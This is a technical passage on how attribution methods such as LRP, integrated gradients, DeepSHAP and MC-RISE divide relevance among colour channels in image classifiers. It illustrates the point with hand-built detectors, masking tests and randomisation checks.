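The network can locate the right object and still get its colour wrong. When asked about a small red ball, it answered "brown", although 88 per cent of the pooled relevance was on the ball. It also answered "brown" when asked about a yellow ball, but none of the relevance was on that ball, and the researchers think the network had looked at a brown cylinder nearby. The pooled map explains this second error well, but it can't show how the red ball's red, green and blue values led to "brown" in the first.

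### A colour detector with known weights

Designing the images does not guarantee that a trained network uses the intended features. In *AttributionLab*, for example, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, each with one shape in the centre and another at the edge. The network classified both images correctly, but when shown the shapes separately, it recognised only those at the edge. The researchers therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand.

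One of these networks receives images with four patches of different colours on a dark grey background and reports which colour has the most pixels. For each target colour, it contains a detector

$$C(r,g,b) = \max\big(0,\; I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big),$$

where $r$, $g$ and $b$ are whole numbers from 0 to 255. $I_R(r)$ is 1 if the red value is exactly right and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms work the same way. The detector's output is 1 only if all three values match.

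The correct explanation gives positive values to pixels of the winning colour, negative values to pixels of the competing colours, and zero to the background. DeepSHAP, a method based on Shapley values, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Integrated gradients passed the test when its baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), but failed with a black baseline, although the two colours look almost the same.

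There is less evidence on LRP. It was close to perfect in a version with white pixels on black, where the network counts the white pixels and outputs the remainder after division by 30. For the colour version, Zhang and colleagues mention LRP among the methods that mark only the winning colour's pixels, but they report no score for it.

Their reference also has one value per pixel. But because the detector's formula is known, one can work out by hand how LRP divides relevance among the colours. Each $I$ consists of neurons that replace negative results with zero:

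$$I_N(x) = \max\big(0,\, I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big),$$

$$I_{>i}(x) = \max\big(0,\, \max(0, x-i) - \max(0, x-i-1)\big).$$

The detector for orange, (255, 127, 0), outputs 1 for an orange pixel. Changing any one of the pixel's three values by a single step turns the output to 0, so all three matter equally. The methods divide the score among them as follows.

| Method | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
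| LRP, epsilon rule throughout, negligible $\varepsilon$ | 255 | 127 | 0 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$), bounded-input rule at the input | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, dark grey baseline | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

Under the epsilon rule, relevance follows the size of each colour value, and the constants receive −381, which brings the sum back to 1. The combination in the second row, which Arras and colleagues found best for location, treats red and green equally. Blue is at its minimum, so the bounded-input rule assigns it no relevance and its third of the score is lost. Integrated gradients divides the score in proportion to each value's distance from the baseline.

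None of the methods gives the equal shares that the detector's behaviour suggests. The example is extreme, since few trained networks would respond to one exact shade, but it shows that a method can find the right pixels and still divide their relevance badly among the colour channels.

### Changing colours and watching the score

Relevance can also be compared with the effect of changing an image. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, propose MC-RISE, which covers random parts of an image with red, green, blue, white or black and records the classifier's confidence. After 8,000 such images, the effect of colour $k$ at pixel $p$ is

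$$S(p,k) = \mathbb{E}\big[f \mid p \text{ has colour } k\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f \mid p \text{ is uncovered}\big],$$

where $f$ is the confidence and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random masks. A positive value means that painting the pixel in this colour tends to raise the confidence. The method needs no access to the network's interior.

To evaluate it, the researchers painted over pixels one at a time, using the most harmful colour for each and starting with the pixels whose repainting should lower the classifier's confidence most. They then measured the area under the confidence curve, where a smaller area is better.

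| Images and network | LIME | RISE | MC-RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | 0.132 | 0.066 | 0.027 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-50 | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.098 |

RISE is the older version of MC-RISE, without colours, and LIME is another masking method. Part of MC-RISE's advantage comes from the measure itself, because only MC-RISE predicts which colour will do the most harm. The large gap for traffic signs and the small one for photographs still fit the expectation that colour matters more for signs. The study did not include LRP.

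In one case, a network mistook a German "priority road" sign for "no vehicles". Painting the centre red strongly raised the confidence in the right answer, and Hatakeyama and colleagues suggest that the network missed the colour red, perhaps because the photograph was overexposed. But a white centre already has the highest value in the red channel, so painting it red only lowers green and blue. The real sign has a yellow centre, and yellow differs from white mainly in its low blue value, so the network may instead have missed the lack of blue.

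Yellow paint would have tested this, but MC-RISE does not use it. To isolate one colour channel, an analyst needs pairs of paints that differ only in that channel. The five MC-RISE paints give only three such pairs: black with red, black with green and black with blue. Adding yellow, magenta and cyan would give twelve pairs, four for each channel.

The extra pairs matter when the colours interact. Suppose a detector computes $\max(0,\, B - R - G)$, so only blue of the eight paints gives a positive output. With the five original paints, changing black to blue raises the output by 1, while changing black to red or green does nothing, so only the blue channel seems to matter. With all eight paints, the average effect is $+\tfrac14$ for blue and $-\tfrac14$ each for red and green. Changing one value at a time from white would show no effect, because the output rises only after both red and green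 have fallen.

Repainting has its own weakness because a network may react unpredictably to colours it has not seen in training. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by adding feature maps that respond to any unfamiliar colour and disturb the pixel count. They then ranked eight explanation methods using three tests that change pixels, and compared these rankings with the ranking from the known answers. A correlation of 1 means full agreement.

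| Test | With disturbance | Without disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (add pixels in order of attribution) | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion (remove them in that order) | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N (remove random sets of pixels) | 0.65 | 0.81 |

These correlations should be read with some caution. Those with the disturbance cover only positive pixels, while those without it cover all relevant pixels, so they aren't directly comparable. They also don't match the rankings printed in the paper, which give −0.36 and 0.76 for insertion. By either calculation, the tests became less reliable when the replacement colour was unfamiliar, in this case black, which is commonly used as a replacement.

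Repainting the coloured digits in white, blue or orange is therefore safer than repainting them in magenta. Even a blue seven is an unfamiliar combination of shape and colour if only zeros were blue in training. Hooker and colleagues' Remove and Retrain method avoids unfamiliar images by replacing the most important pixels with an average colour and training a new network on the altered images. But, as Arras and colleagues object, this evaluates a different network from the one an analyst wants to explain.

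### When relevance and effect differ

A colour channel can have high relevance and little effect if the network has other evidence for the same answer. Suppose a pooling step keeps the larger of two signals, 1.0 from the blue values and 0.9 from the red ones. If LRP sends all relevance to the larger signal, blue receives 1.0 and red receives none. Removing the blue signal lowers the score by only 0.1, because the pooling step then keeps the red signal. Removing red alone changes nothing, while removing both lowers the score by the full 1.0. The watermark on the safe in the previous section is a similar case.

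The reverse happens when a response has reached its limit. Suppose a network detects a blue tint from the red value of a stroke and computes

$$f = 1 - \max(0,\, 4R - 3).$$

The score is 0 for a white stroke, where $R = 1$. It rises to 1 as the tint lowers red to 0.75, and stays at 1 for any stronger tint. For a pure blue stroke, the neuron is inactive and, as in an earlier example, relevance propagation assigns the whole score to the constant. Yet the score depends only on red, and restoring red to 1 would reduce it to 0.

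Halving the tint would not reveal this, because the score is still 1 at $R = 0.5$. An analyst should therefore remove a colour in several steps, starting from the original image, and plot the score at each step. A curve that is flat at first and then drops steeply suggests such a limit. If the curve stays flat throughout, the analyst should also change the colours in combination before concluding that the network ignores them.

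### Networks with random weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing explanation methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and comparing the explanations before and after. An explanation that hardly changes can't depend much on what the network has learned. According to Arras and colleagues, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this check, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed.

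Their own results were almost the opposite. Guided Backpropagation had a mass accuracy of 0.58 and Grad-CAM only 0.09. They argue that the check is too far removed from actual predictions because it changes the network being studied.

The two results are compatible, however, because a method can depend on the weights and still be too coarse to find small objects. For objects of more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55. Passing the randomisation check is a minimum requirement and doesn't establish that an explanation is accurate.

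Channel totals can fail this check simply because they reflect the colours in the image. For a pure blue digit on black, with values from 0 to 1, the epsilon rule assigns all the pixel relevance to the blue channel in any network, trained or random. This result is therefore not evidence that the network has learned to use blue.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf raised a more specific objection in 2020. They found that, for several methods including LRP, the explanation becomes independent of the network's higher layers because relevance is mixed repeatedly as it moves down. Suppose each layer has two neurons. At each step down, the first neuron passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30 per cent to the second, while the second neuron passes 40 per cent to the first and 60 per cent to the second. The table shows the first neuron's share of the relevance for two opposite starting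 points.

| Steps down | All relevance starts in the first neuron | All relevance starts in the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 4 | 57.5% | 56.7% |

After four steps, the relevance hardly depends on where it started. If one neuron stood for "blue" and the other for "orange", their explanations would look almost the same at the input. Rules that produce only positive shares are most prone to this, because negative shares can preserve the difference.

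Arras and colleagues reply that they saw no such problem in their 12-layer network, and suggest that it may mainly affect very deep networks. Their design supports this observation for the location of relevance in the image. The question enters the network only after the convolutional layers, which process the image the same way whatever the question is. The maps therefore could not single out the right object if they had lost all information from the later layers.

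This reply doesn't settle the matter for colour. Convolutional layers pass relevance only to nearby positions, so it stays near the right object even if mixing has erased the difference between feature maps at that position. A relevance map could highlight the correct ball and still divide its relevance among red, green and blue in the same way for every question.

The comparison with random concept vectors recommended earlier can also reveal this problem. This check is more important in deep classifiers than in the digit networks, which have only two convolutional layers and so allow little mixing.

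### Different explanations for the same predictions

Hatakeyama and colleagues conclude that methods based on inputs and outputs are probably more faithful than gradient-based methods. They cite three papers from 2019 whose authors manipulated gradient-based explanations independently of the classifier's output. Kindermans and colleagues' checkered pattern, described earlier, is a simple example of this manipulation.

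Colour channels offer an easy way to do this, because their values are often tied together. In black, white and pure blue pixels, red and green are always equal. Now consider the family of detectors

$$f_\lambda = 2 - (1-\lambda)R - (1+\lambda)G .$$

Whenever $R = G$, the output is $2 - 2R$ for every $\lambda$. So all these detectors give the same output on every image that contains only these three colours, but their explanations for a blue pixel differ.

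| $\lambda$ | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The percentages follow from the bounded-input rule with values from 0 to 1. Someone who wanted to hide a network's use of red could choose $\lambda = 1$ without changing any prediction on such images.

Channel relevance totals can mislead even without an attacker. If a training set has only white and blue digits on black, red and green always have identical values, so ordinary gradient training changes their first-layer weights by identical amounts. Any difference between those weights comes from their random starting values. Equal relevance totals for red and green would then result from how training works and wouldn't show that the network had learned to use both. Adding orange digits would allow the weight changes to differ, because orange has different red and green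 values.

Changing the inputs only partly solves this. A cyan pixel, (0, 1, 1), gives an output of 1 when $\lambda = 0$ and 0.5 when $\lambda = 0.5$, so repainting a stroke in cyan shows the difference. But cyan never occurred in training, and the network's response to it reflects the same leftover weights. For images like those in training, there is no fact about which of the two colours the network uses, so the analyst should report the combined total for red and green.

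### Sensitivity to the propagation rules

How well LRP locates objects depends strongly on its settings. Arras and colleagues obtained the mass accuracy of 0.85 with the alpha-beta rule ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$) in the hidden layers and the bounded-input rule at the input. Using the alpha-beta rule at the input as well lowered the accuracy to 0.80. Using the epsilon rule in the last three layers did little harm, but using it in all fully connected layers made the results worse, and using it throughout the network made them very poor.

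Integrated gradients was at least as sensitive. Its mass accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.27 when the researchers changed the baseline from the average colour of the training images to black. The training images have a grey background, so with a black baseline the uninformative background counts as a change.

The researchers chose the best settings for every method on the same questions they used for scoring, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. With these settings, LRP's mass accuracy was still 0.82 on more complex questions, measured on the objects that each question singles out. In ordinary use, there is no known answer to guide the choice of settings, and the best ones may not carry over to another network. For example, the combination with the epsilon rule near the output is common for photographs but brought no improvement here.

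These results concern location, so they don't show which rule is best for channel totals. A direct test would use a network whose response to each colour is known, such as versions of the hand-built detectors with smoother responses and a wider range of colours. For each image, one would change the red, green and blue values separately and together, record the change in the score, and compare it with the changes in the channel totals under several rules. If a rule ranked the colours correctly in most images, including those with zero values and saturated responses, that would be a reason to prefer it for colour. Until then, an analyst can calculate the totals under several reasonable rules and report the range. A ranking that changes with the rule should not count as evidence about the network.
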